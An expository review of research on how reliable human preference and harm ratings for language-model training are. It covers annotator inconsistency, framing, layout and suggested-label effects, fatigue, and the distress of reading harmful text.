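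The psychologist Paul Slovic described a milder problem, which is that people construct a preference when they need one, from whichever considerations come to mind, rather than consulting a complete list they already hold. An annotator who values both tact and frankness might sincerely reward a chatbot for declining to criticise a celebrity, then an hour later, just as sincerely, mark down the same reply for dodging the question. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who would choose A over B in 75% of situations has a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable.

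Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found in 1971 that how people are asked can reverse their preference. Offered two bets, people may choose a likely small win over an unlikely large one, but put a higher price on the unlikely one. One explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize. Developers use both choices and scores to rate text, so they could see similar reversals.

Wording alone can also change answers, which psychologists call a framing effect. More people choose a treatment when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate. People also answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) note in *Annotation Sensitivity* that wording affects answers to questions about opinions more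 than answers to questions about facts.

Ghafouri and colleagues expect people to have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than the other. They worry more about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where annotators may face questions they have never considered before.

### Rating the same thing twice

To find out how stable annotators' ratings are, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated.

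*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people held with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, so that earlier scores wouldn't influence later ones. Up to four models replied to the opening message. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two replies to each further message.

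The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains ratings of requests to a chatbot, whereas PRISM contains ratings of chatbot answers. In *PluriHarms*, 100 people scored the same 150 requests from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). A language model wrote the requests at eleven levels of harm, so these are also ratings of machine-generated text. The researchers chose mostly requests from the middle levels, where they expected people to disagree.

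Ghafouri and colleagues converted each prompt into a vector (a list of numbers representing its meaning) and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair:

$$\text{similarity}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A similarity of 1 means the vectors $u$ and $v$ point in the same direction. The cut-off was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same request twice. A pair counted as inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a person's pairs. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were.

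Both totals include differences that may be reasonable. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical replies, and people may have had good reasons to score the others differently. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues apply the same cut-off to a wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs and find 55% inconsistent. This pool probably consists largely of different replies to the same message, which participants were supposed to tell apart. Four replies to an opening message make six pairs, so the 8,011 conversations could supply about 48,000 such pairs. The paper also reports that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, which is close to the result for the wider pool and may have the same problem.

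The best evidence from PRISM is 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were identical. The scores in these cases differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average difference of 35. One person typed "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by their likely cause. They called 25 of them non-attitudes, because greetings, thanks and plain facts gave people little to have a preference about. Another 14 were constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. In four cases, the annotator seemed confused or careless. For example, the same person gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's message. The last case, about whether someone who leads an insurrection can be a good person, looked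 like a real opinion that hadn't settled.

PRISM's design may also explain some of these cases. After the opening message, participants scored two replies from the same model, which could be identical. Someone who thought they had to pick a winner might have lowered one score for that reason alone. In one case, with scores of 100 and 50, the user had thanked the model, and the reply mentioned the investment tips it had just given. Such a specific reply is unlikely to appear in two separate conversations, so both copies may well have come from the same screen. This can't fully explain the three scores for the greeting, because no message received more than two replies from one model. But people may also have scored each reply relative to the others shown with it, and "Hi there!" could have looked curt next to three warmer greetings.

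The sorting also depended partly on the type of content. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from the rule that nobody has real preferences about greetings. Ghafouri and colleagues examined only inconsistent cases, so their 44 cases are evidence that large swings happen, but not of how often. The clearest non-attitudes also do the least damage, since a model that learns random scores for "Hi there!" hasn't learned anything harmful. The 14 constructed preferences are more worrying because they concern the kinds of judgement that developers want from people.

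### Same request, different words

The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of requests. In three pairs, a researcher judged that both versions asked for the same thing. In the other four, one version asked for something worse, such as more graphic detail about animal abuse.

Annotators should score the two versions differently in those four pairs, but the total of 240 counts any difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. The appendix makes it possible to separate the reasonable differences from the others:

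| Difference of more than 15 points | Observations |
|---|---|
| Two versions of the same request | 82 |
| Worse request scored as less harmful | 31 |
| Worse request scored as more harmful | 106 |

The remaining 21 of the 240 were presumably differences of exactly 15 points. In the 106 cases in the last row, annotators correctly distinguished a worse request from a milder one. Excluding those and the 21 borderline cases leaves 113 inconsistent observations out of 673, or 17%. Ghafouri and colleagues count only differences of more than 30 points between equivalent requests, which gives 11.6%.

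In the most extreme case, one person scored two requests for help with pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety systems 100 and 0. The first mentioned overriding "boron control systems" and ignoring alarms. The second asked for a plan to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the requests as equivalent, but a reader who knows little about reactors might take the second for an ordinary engineering question. The difference in scores would then come from a gap in knowledge rather than a missing preference, though the effect on the rating is the same.

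Wording can cause either random or systematic error. About 24% of people scored the two reactor requests more than 30 points apart, and the average fell from 80 to 65 with the milder wording. Hiring more annotators would not remove that difference. Another pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app, once as a "security researcher" and once as someone studying the subject. Here 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49, because the individual differences cancelled out. With only three equivalent pairs, it is impossible to say which pattern is more common. (A follow-up survey by the same researchers found wording effects too, but it had just 15 participants.)

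Ghafouri and colleagues also describe how annotators may interpret the same criterion differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean comforting. Repeating items can't detect this problem, because each annotator could still give an item the same score every time.

### Are consistent annotators harsher?

If inconsistent annotators lean in one direction, they could bias a dataset's average ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this by grouping the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator $a$ and each theme $t$ with at least five requests, they calculated an inconsistency ratio:

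$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}^{\text{rand}}_{a}(t)\right]}$$

The ratio is the variance, or spread, of an annotator's scores within a theme, divided by the average variance of random samples of the same size from all of that annotator's scores. A ratio near 1 means that scores within the theme vary about as much as scores for unrelated requests.

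The half of annotators with the lower ratios gave scores 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are systematically more lenient. They report that removing these annotators changes the majority verdict (harmful or not) for 18.6% of requests.

The appendix supports a smaller number than 18.6%. In its simulation, groups of five annotators voted on each request, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 of 150 requests (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. The researchers report no comparison with randomly chosen halves, which would also have changed some close verdicts.

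A more serious problem is that the ratio measures how much people's scores vary across different requests on one theme, not whether they contradict themselves. Li and colleagues deliberately chose requests that varied in harm. Someone who gives 100 to anything that mentions self-harm gets a lower ratio and a higher average score than someone who distinguishes a prevention question from a dangerous one. Some of the link between consistency and harshness may therefore come from people who judge the topic and ignore the details.

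A ceiling effect could add to the link. Scores can't go above 100, so the scores of people who find most requests very harmful have little room to vary. If a person's average is 50, the variance can be as high as 2,500, but if the average is 90, it can't exceed 900. Dividing by the annotator's typical variance corrects for this when the ceiling compresses all of their scores equally, but may not when it affects some themes more than others.

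Suppose two annotators agree on which requests are worse and would never change a score. The strict one scores each request 40 points higher than the lenient one does, up to the limit of 100.

| | Lenient annotator | Strict annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for five severe requests | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| Scores for five mild requests | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 |
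| Ratio for the severe theme | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Ratio for the mild theme | 0.27 | 0.48 |

On the severe theme, the ceiling alone makes the strict annotator look about seven times as consistent. The effect reverses on the mild theme, and the averages across both themes are nearly equal, at 0.27 and 0.26. So the ceiling makes strict annotators look more consistent overall only if mild requests count towards an annotator's typical variance but are missing from the themes. This is plausible, because the language models that assigned the themes could leave a request without one, and were most likely to do so for harmless requests.

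A ceiling effect therefore probably explains part of the link, but we can't tell how much from the published averages. One test would be to repeat the analysis using only requests with average scores near 50, where neither end of the scale matters much. Another would be to check whether the most lenient annotators, who score nearly everything close to 0, also look consistent, as they should if the limits of the scale are responsible.

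### Objections to the argument

One objection that Ghafouri and colleagues address is that statisticians already have a solution, because a model can give every annotator and every item its own level of noise. They reply that one noise model shouldn't treat non-attitudes and constructed preferences alike, because a non-attitude contains no information about someone's values, while a constructed preference contains some as long as the framing stays the same. That seems right. They also argue that such models are poorly suited to errors that lean towards leniency, but this argument is only as convincing as the inconsistency ratio it relies on.

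Inattention is a simpler explanation for the erratic scores. Ghafouri and colleagues say that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content, and persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently. This is a good reply for the reactor requests, where attentive people could easily have reacted to different words. It is weaker for greetings, because a bored annotator and one with no opinion would give the same erratic scores.

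Another objection is that RLHF already works because errors average out over many judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that only random errors average out. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in the datasets developers use, or how much they affect trained models. They respond to the concern that testing for consistency costs too much by saying that repeating a small share of items would be informative. They accept that automatic rewards may make human feedback less important, but point out that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still depend on it.

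### Choosing and scoring

Lichtenstein and Slovic's results with bets suggest that annotators might prefer one response in a direct comparison but give the other a higher score. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this with 33 computer science students and 720 pairs of machine-generated responses from HH-RLHF. The students scored each response on its own from 1 to 5. At a different time, they saw the same responses in pairs and chose A, B or neither. Two students judged each pair.

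The two formats led to the same preference only 60% of the time. In most of the mismatches, a student preferred one response in one format and had no preference in the other. This is unsurprising because two responses can easily get the same score on a five-point scale. Students reversed their preference in 12% of cases.

The 12% rate at which students contradicted themselves after switching formats is almost as high as the rate at which they contradicted one another. Two students preferred opposite responses in 14% of cases when they scored the responses separately and in 19% when they compared them directly. Some of the self-contradictions would probably have happened without a change of format, because the students were judging the same text a second time. A group that used the same format twice would have shown how many.

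Neither format produced clearly better agreement. Kappa, weighted by the size of each disagreement, was 0.48 for separate scores and 0.43 for comparisons. Yang and colleagues found that comparisons worked far better than rubric scores for lawyers, but they measured whether the lawyers recovered a known order of quality, which agreement can't show. The lawyers also scored against a detailed rubric, whereas the students gave one overall score.

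Pairs that the students disagreed about strongly in one format mostly had smaller disagreements in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous in themselves. But with only two people rating each pair, a large disagreement can easily be due to chance, so the overlap between formats would have been fairly low anyway.

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected explanations from people who scored machine-generated responses and from people who ranked them. Explanations for rankings tended to be longer and to focus on the differences between the responses. In one example where the two methods disagreed, the people ranking the responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. The formats may differ partly because a dull response can seem adequate until people compare it with a livelier one.

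### Position on the screen

In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied mainly LLM judges but also tested 75 crowdworkers. Each person judged 15 pairs of language model answers twice, once in each order, and had to open answer A before answer B. If someone chose the same position both times, and so preferred a different answer each time, the researchers counted it as order bias.

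People did this in 20% of pairs, which could happen without any position bias. Someone tossing a coin would pick the first answer both times in 25% of pairs and the last answer both times in another 25%. The 20% is hard to interpret because Koo and colleagues report only the larger of these two shares for people. If it refers to the first position, people might have had no firm preference in 80% of pairs and guessed without bias, choosing the first answer twice in a quarter of them. Or they might have had no firm preference in only 20% of pairs and always chosen the first answer in those, which would be the strongest possible position bias. The share of pairs in which people chose the last answer twice would distinguish these explanations, since it would be 20% under the first and zero under the second.

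In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, students preferred response A in 43% of comparisons and response B in 37%, probably because the A responses were slightly better rather than because of their position. Response A also got higher scores when students saw each response alone, including a top score 23% of the time compared with 16% for response B. Neither study found clear evidence that people favour a position when they judge machine-generated text, although neither can rule out a small effect.

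### One screen or several

Annotators often answer several questions about the same text, and designers must decide how to arrange the questions. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned 917 people in the United States to one of five layouts for labelling 3,000 tweets as hateful, offensive, both or neither. Each tweet received labels from three people in each layout. People wrote the tweets, so the results may not carry over exactly to machine-generated text.

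| Layout | Labelled hateful | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hateful first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hateful, then all for offensive | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hateful | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The tweets and definitions were the same throughout, but annotators applied a quarter more hate speech labels in the layout with the most than in the layout with the fewest. Putting everything on one screen produced the fewest labels for both hate speech and offensive language. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. It may encourage satisficing, or giving an acceptable answer with little effort. Someone who has ticked "offensive" can move on without thinking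 about hate speech, while a separate screen makes them answer that question too.

An earlier experiment in Jacob Beck's dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), complicates this explanation. According to Kern and colleagues, people in that study labelled 40.0% of tweets offensive when both questions were on one screen, but about 34% to 35% when they were on separate screens. That is the opposite of the later result. In both studies, people found more hate speech when the question about it came first, with 46.6% against 39.3% in the earlier one. So layout can shift the results by several percentage points, but it's hard to predict in which direction.

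Some of the differences in the table may come from tiredness, since people went through all their tweets twice in the last two layouts. Kern and colleagues also suggest tiredness as a reason models trained to detect offensive language did worse when tested on labels from the layout that put the question about offensive language last.

### Suggested answers

To save time, developers can have a language model suggest a label and ask a person to check it. This risks anchoring, in which a value seen earlier pulls a later judgement towards it. Anchoring can also make annotators look more reliable than they are, because people who start from the same suggestion tend to give similar labels. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, had 77 crowdworkers rate chatbot output and found more consistent ratings in two of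 their experimental conditions. They suspect anchoring was the reason.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 annotators tag excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston with themes such as vaccine hesitancy or housing. Some annotators saw tags suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, and others worked without suggestions for comparison. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it.

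The suggestions significantly changed which tags the excerpts received but didn't save time. People working without suggestions took 54 seconds on average on the New York excerpts, while those with suggestions took between 66 and 91 seconds, although the longer times included an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. People with suggestions generally felt more confident. They failed about as many basic comprehension checks as everyone else, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the change in tags.

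Schroeder and colleagues found that language models appeared more accurate when graded against tags from people who had seen the models' suggestions. A developer who built a test set this way would be partly grading the model against its own answers.

The excerpts in that study came from people, and many had no single correct set of tags. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the main experiment on suggested labels in Beck's dissertation, used a task with right answers. It showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions described as correct "according to the AI". The researchers had written the suggestions themselves so that they could control the errors.

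The researchers expected first impressions to matter. For half of the participants, the first three suggestions were all correct, and for the other half, all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how people handled the remaining seven suggestions. People may have judged each table afresh, or arrived with firm beliefs about AI that three examples couldn't change.

Making suggestions harder to reject had a small effect. Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer than the other half. Beck and colleagues present this as a risk because these participants accepted more wrong suggestions. But these participants also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. That difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for people's backgrounds and attitudes. A bonus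 for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect.

People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the participants a week earlier, and those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors. People caught 82% of misspelled figures but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. Everyone in this experiment worked with suggestions, so it can't show how many of these errors people would have made on their own.

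Neither study asked people which of two machine-generated answers was better. Koo and colleagues came closest, in another of their experiments with 75 crowdworkers. They added a made-up note to each comparison that 85% of people believed one of the answers was better, then showed the same pair again with the note favouring the other answer. Someone choosing at random would follow the note both times, and so reverse their verdict, in 25% of pairs. The crowdworkers did so in 47%.

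## What does fatigue do to ratings?

An annotator who has compared responses for four hours may judge the next pair less carefully than the first. Tiredness builds up within a session and goes away with rest. Boredom builds up over weeks of similar tasks, and a night's sleep may not cure it. Ratings can also change because of drift, a gradual shift in how someone reads the instructions, such as a growing readiness to call a blunt answer "unhelpful". A drifting annotator may be wide awake and working hard, so shorter sessions wouldn't help. (Distressing content can wear people down too, however little of it they read in a day.)

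The timing of a change in ratings helps to tell drift from tiredness. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), annotators marked whether contrasting phrases in research papers were annoying. One annotator marked 5.6% of phrases from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch. Tiredness should have changed it as the work went on, so drift is the better explanation. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), by contrast, one annotator's errors clustered towards the end of each set of texts, and the researchers suspected failing attention or overload.

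### Shortcuts and other signs

People who are tired or bored have a reason to satisfice, which means settling for an answer that seems good enough. Kern and colleagues note that some survey respondents even give answers they know to be wrong if that shortens the questionnaire. In a pairwise comparison, an annotator could satisfice by choosing the more polished response without checking its facts.

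How much fatigue distorts ratings depends on the shortcut tired annotators take. Suppose one answer is better but shorter, and 70% of careful annotators choose it. If 30% of annotators are too tired to read properly and choose at random, the better answer still gets 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 64% of the votes. If the tired annotators all choose the longer answer, the better one gets 49% and loses.

Nobody seems to have tested whether annotators rely more on length as they tire. Researchers with timestamps could check by fitting the length term from Chatbot Arena's style adjustment separately to comparisons from the start and end of each session. A larger effect of length at the end would suggest that tired annotators rely on it more.

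Other signs of fatigue are easier to measure but also have causes besides fatigue. Long runs of the same label can mean that someone has stopped reading. But *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn) found in three datasets that giving a label can make people more or less likely to give it again. Someone who expects "yes" and "no" to be equally common, for example, may hesitate to answer "yes" three times in a row. Runs can therefore be longer or shorter than chance would produce even when nobody is tired.

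People also speed up as they work, which could mean carelessness or skill. Crowdworkers who checked claims about COVID-19 for *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) spent far longer on the first statements than on the last, and searched for less evidence over time. The researchers could not say whether fatigue, boredom or learning was responsible. Speed is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), where people labelled videos, time spent correlated only weakly with the share of the correct labels they found (0.227) and barely at all with the share of their labels that were correct (0.036).

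Falling agreement between annotators is the most widely used warning sign of fatigue. But agreement can also fall because the texts get harder or one annotator's standards drift, and it won't fall if all the annotators adopt the same shortcut.

### Seven batches of tweets

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) tracked most of these signs in one project. Three students, all native speakers of the southern African language Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They practised on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements, then labelled the rest in seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May. The results may not carry over to ratings of machine-generated text, because people wrote the tweets and the students labelled sentiment, not preference.

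Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. If people guessing at random would pick each of the five labels equally often, as this study's version of kappa requires, then two annotators agreed on about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end. The sharpest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. The decline isn't visible in the kappa for the whole dataset, which was 0.76 and is conventionally considered "excellent".

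Tweet length made almost no difference to agreement, and neither did how clearly a tweet was in Setswana. Faster labeling didn't explain the decline either. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the practice round to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but most of that drop came between the first two batches, when kappa held steady. The annotators also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about.

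Runs of identical labels did grow. The average run rose from 1.4–1.5 tweets in the practice round to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, mostly because of two of the annotators. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on "autopilot". But even attentive annotators produce runs, because some labels are common. The finished dataset is about 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive. If those labels came in random order, the average run would be

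$$\frac{1}{1 - (0.43^2 + 0.42^2 + 0.15^2)} \approx 1.6$$

An attentive annotator who labelled 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would produce runs of identical labels averaging 1.85 tweets. Drift towards "neutral", or a batch with more neutral tweets, could therefore lengthen the runs by about as much as the study found. Shuffling each annotator's labels within a batch and measuring the runs again would show how much of the increase autopilot could explain.

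The kinds of disagreement could also help separate drift from inattention. The most common was between negative and neutral, with 1,448 cases, followed by positive and neutral, with 420. The instructions told annotators to label a factual statement about a bad event neutral and an explicit judgement negative, a distinction that people could easily come to apply differently. Drift would mostly add disagreements between those two labels, while inattention should add all kinds. But the paper supports both readings. One passage describes confusion between negative and neutral as growing in the later batches, and another describes it as stable while confusion grew across all pairs of labels.

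The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy levels and similar views of borderline cases, and that both diverge when they label it days apart.

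One problem with this explanation is that the early batches also had the shortest gaps between labels, averaging under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the last. The apparent effect of the gap could therefore come from anything else that changed over those weeks, including boredom and coursework. The fifth batch, where kappa dropped most, coincided with end-of-quarter tests and deadlines. Comparing tweets with short and long gaps from the same batch would help, but the study reports no such comparison.

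The students may also have gone through the tweets in step, either sitting together or on a shared call. All three labeled 901 tweets within a minute of one another, and only 120 between a minute and an hour apart. People working at their own pace would be expected to drift apart faster. If two start together and one takes 10 seconds per tweet while the other takes 12, they are a minute apart after 30 tweets. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but they could still have talked.

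The kappas in the table fit this explanation better than they fit gradual change. Kappa drops from 0.98 to 0.80 once the gap exceeds a minute, then stays there for gaps of up to a day. If people's standards shifted gradually, agreement should be lower after half a day than after half an hour. Near-perfect agreement is also surprising for independent annotators, given how often the same three people later disagreed about what counts as negative.

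Kappa is about 0.68 without those 901 tweets. Switching from labelling together to labelling separately could therefore lower agreement by nearly as much as reported, even if nobody got tired. Fatigue may still have contributed, especially to the low agreement on tweets with gaps of more than a day, but the study can't show how much. Without an answer key, it also can't show whether the later labels were less accurate or only less alike.

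### Practice

Annotators gain experience even as they get tired or bored. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) followed thousands of crowdworkers for up to nine months as they described images, wrote questions about them, or checked other people's questions and answers. Among those who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy barely changed, going from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking. Checkers also became about 25% faster.

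Few of these workers satisficed (did just enough to get by). About 7% of those writing descriptions and 2% of those writing questions used stock phrases that would suit almost any image. These phrases could still be correct, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. In a follow-up experiment with 1,134 people, Hata and colleagues set the pass mark at either 70% or 96%. Average accuracy was between 93% and 96% with either pass mark, so people didn't cut their effort to the minimum needed to get paid.

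These results are good evidence against a general decline in quality over months, but weaker evidence about a long day's work. The crowdworkers could stop whenever they felt tired, unlike annotators with a daily quota. The analysis also placed each worker's tasks on a single timeline, which would average out a decline that recurred each afternoon. And most of the questions, such as whether the zebras in a picture have stripes, had clear answers. Choosing between two plausible essays takes more effort and leaves more room for shortcuts.

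Average accuracy can also hide large changes in individual performance. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines sessions in which each person labelled 200 images. Overall accuracy was 94.9%, but one annotator was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved at first, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. The researchers chose these cases for their patterns, so the cases show that such declines happen but not how often.

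The best evidence on how practice affects people who rate machine-generated text comes from *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 25 annotators labelled AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Each labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and the original 30 again in the last week. Average time per dialogue fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes. Psychologists and communication experts listed more possible consequences of giving in to the influence (3.3 per dialogue, up from 2.3), while teachers, parents and teenagers listed about as many as before.

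The experts' lists didn't get shorter over four weeks of work, although boredom might have shortened them. But longer lists aren't necessarily better, and everyone had seen the 30 dialogues before. Agreement about which techniques of influence a dialogue contained stayed almost the same, at 0.32 and 0.33 on a scale similar to kappa. That could mean that practice and fatigue both had little effect, or that they cancelled each other out.

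### Evidence from chatbot output

People sometimes cite a study of a labelling tool for the claim that annotators tire after about an hour. Henley and Piorkowski (2024), in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, had 10 employees of a technology company label customers' conversations with a chatbot, for 25 minutes in a spreadsheet and 25 minutes in a new tool. They mention "signs of fatigue after an hour of annotating" in their conclusion but give no data for it, and nobody labelled for more than 50 minutes in total. Their measurements suggest the opposite, since all 10 people completed more labels in their second 25 minutes than in their first, whichever tool they used second.

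*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports the only hourly rates of decline for comparisons of chatbot responses. Fifteen professional annotators worked in three groups of five. Quality fell by 0.08 per hour for people choosing between two responses, 0.06 for people using a five-point scale, and 0.03 for people using Du's own method of setting sliders for and against each response. Du never defines "quality" or says how long the sessions lasted. If quality runs from 0 to 1, a fall of 0.08 per hour would add up to 0.64 over an eight-hour day, which is hard to believe. The differences could also just reflect who was in each group, since each had only five people and Du gives no margins of error.

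*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a study in which seven students of English or psychology each compared 60 pairs of machine-written stories over a week. The stories were about 500 words long, and students typically spent about five minutes on a pair. The researchers timed every comparison to look for fatigue and describe the pace as stable. Afterwards, four students reported no fatigue and three reported some. Of those three, one thought it would have changed their choices and two answered "maybe".

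A steady pace is only mildly reassuring, since the Setswana annotators' speed was little related to their agreement. One student took just 108 seconds on a typical pair, which would mean reading over 500 words a minute even if answering the six questions took no time. The researchers kept this student's answers, citing professional reading experience and a consistent pace, and found that leaving them out hardly changed the results. A drop in agreement couldn't have served as a warning sign in this study either, because agreement was only 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and had almost no room to fall.

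*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) reports fewer labelling errors when software considers annotators' mood and fatigue in assigning work. But the annotators were simulated, and the 2% and 4% losses of performance from fatigue were assumptions, so the results can't show how fatigue affects real people's ratings.

### How to isolate fatigue

No published study seems to isolate the effect of fatigue on preference judgements of machine-generated text, whether by crowdworkers or by specialists such as lawyers and doctors. Measuring that effect requires knowing how often rested people change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, so tired annotators who contradicted themselves a third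 of the time would be about as consistent as normal.

In one possible experiment, experienced annotators would judge a set of pairs while fresh. Three days later, they would all spend three hours on other comparisons. Half would then judge the original pairs again immediately, and the other half after a night's sleep. Both groups would have had the same practice, and drift that lasts overnight would affect them about equally, so the main difference would be rest. Each person should see the pairs in a different random order, so that the difficult ones don't all come at the end.

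A test of fatigue should include some pairs of answers in which the better one is known, and it should be the longer one in half of these pairs and the shorter one in the rest. If tired raters choose the longer answer more often in both halves, fatigue produces a systematic error; if they only become less consistent, the error is random. Repeating the test after several weeks, alongside equally experienced raters who have just returned from a long break, would help to measure boredom.

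The experiment would need about 1,400 repeated judgements from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in consistency from 68% to 63%. It would need more if each person supplied many of the judgements.

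## How much distress does rating harmful text cause?

Some annotators spend hours reading threats, racist abuse or descriptions of suicide, because developers want models that recognise such text and avoid writing it. In one company's survey, 62% of annotators said at least once that this work had a worse effect on them than similar work without such language. In another survey at the same company, annotators said so in only 2% of responses. Workers in Kenya have told journalists that the job traumatised them. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers counted the answers and what the annotators read.

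### Where annotators encounter harmful text

Developers use harm labels to train a filter, a separate program that removes hateful, violent or sexual text from training data or blocks it before it reaches users. A filter needs many examples of the worst text, so the annotators who label them may read little else.

People who make preference judgements see a different mix. To teach a chatbot how to answer someone who is thinking about suicide, developers need annotators to compare possible answers, one of which may be cruel or dangerous. The rest of the batch may be about recipes and spreadsheets, so a distressing prompt can come as a surprise. *Locating Risk* (2025) describes a composite crowdworker, based on published accounts of such work, who accepts a task for a mental health chatbot and then writes, "I never would have clicked on this if I had known."

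Red teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harmful output it will produce. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) explain that a red-teamer may have to adopt the persona of a harasser or a sex trafficker, invent a plan that such a person might use, and then judge how harmful the model's output is. *When Testing AI Tests Us* points out that red-teamers help to create the harmful text, unlike social media moderators, who review what other people have posted. Red teaming can also produce preference judgements. In a project at Anthropic, red-teamers saw two responses after each message and chose the more harmful one, and the company trained a reward model on their choices.

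This work can cause several kinds of harm. Secondary traumatic stress involves symptoms of trauma, such as intrusive memories, after learning about terrible things that happened to other people. Burnout is exhaustion and detachment after long strain at work, and it can occur without upsetting content. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* cites research that attributes burnout among moderators to their factory-like routine.

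Desensitisation, a weaker emotional reaction after repeated exposure, may make a shift easier to get through, but the numbness can spread to the rest of a person's life. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), a Kenyan man who annotated pornographic video for eight hours a day says that he stopped feeling anything when he saw someone naked, and that this damaged his marriage. He had a second job writing sexual messages to strangers, so the video may not have been the only cause. Desensitisation also makes harm harder for researchers to measure, because an annotator who has gone numb may truthfully report little distress.

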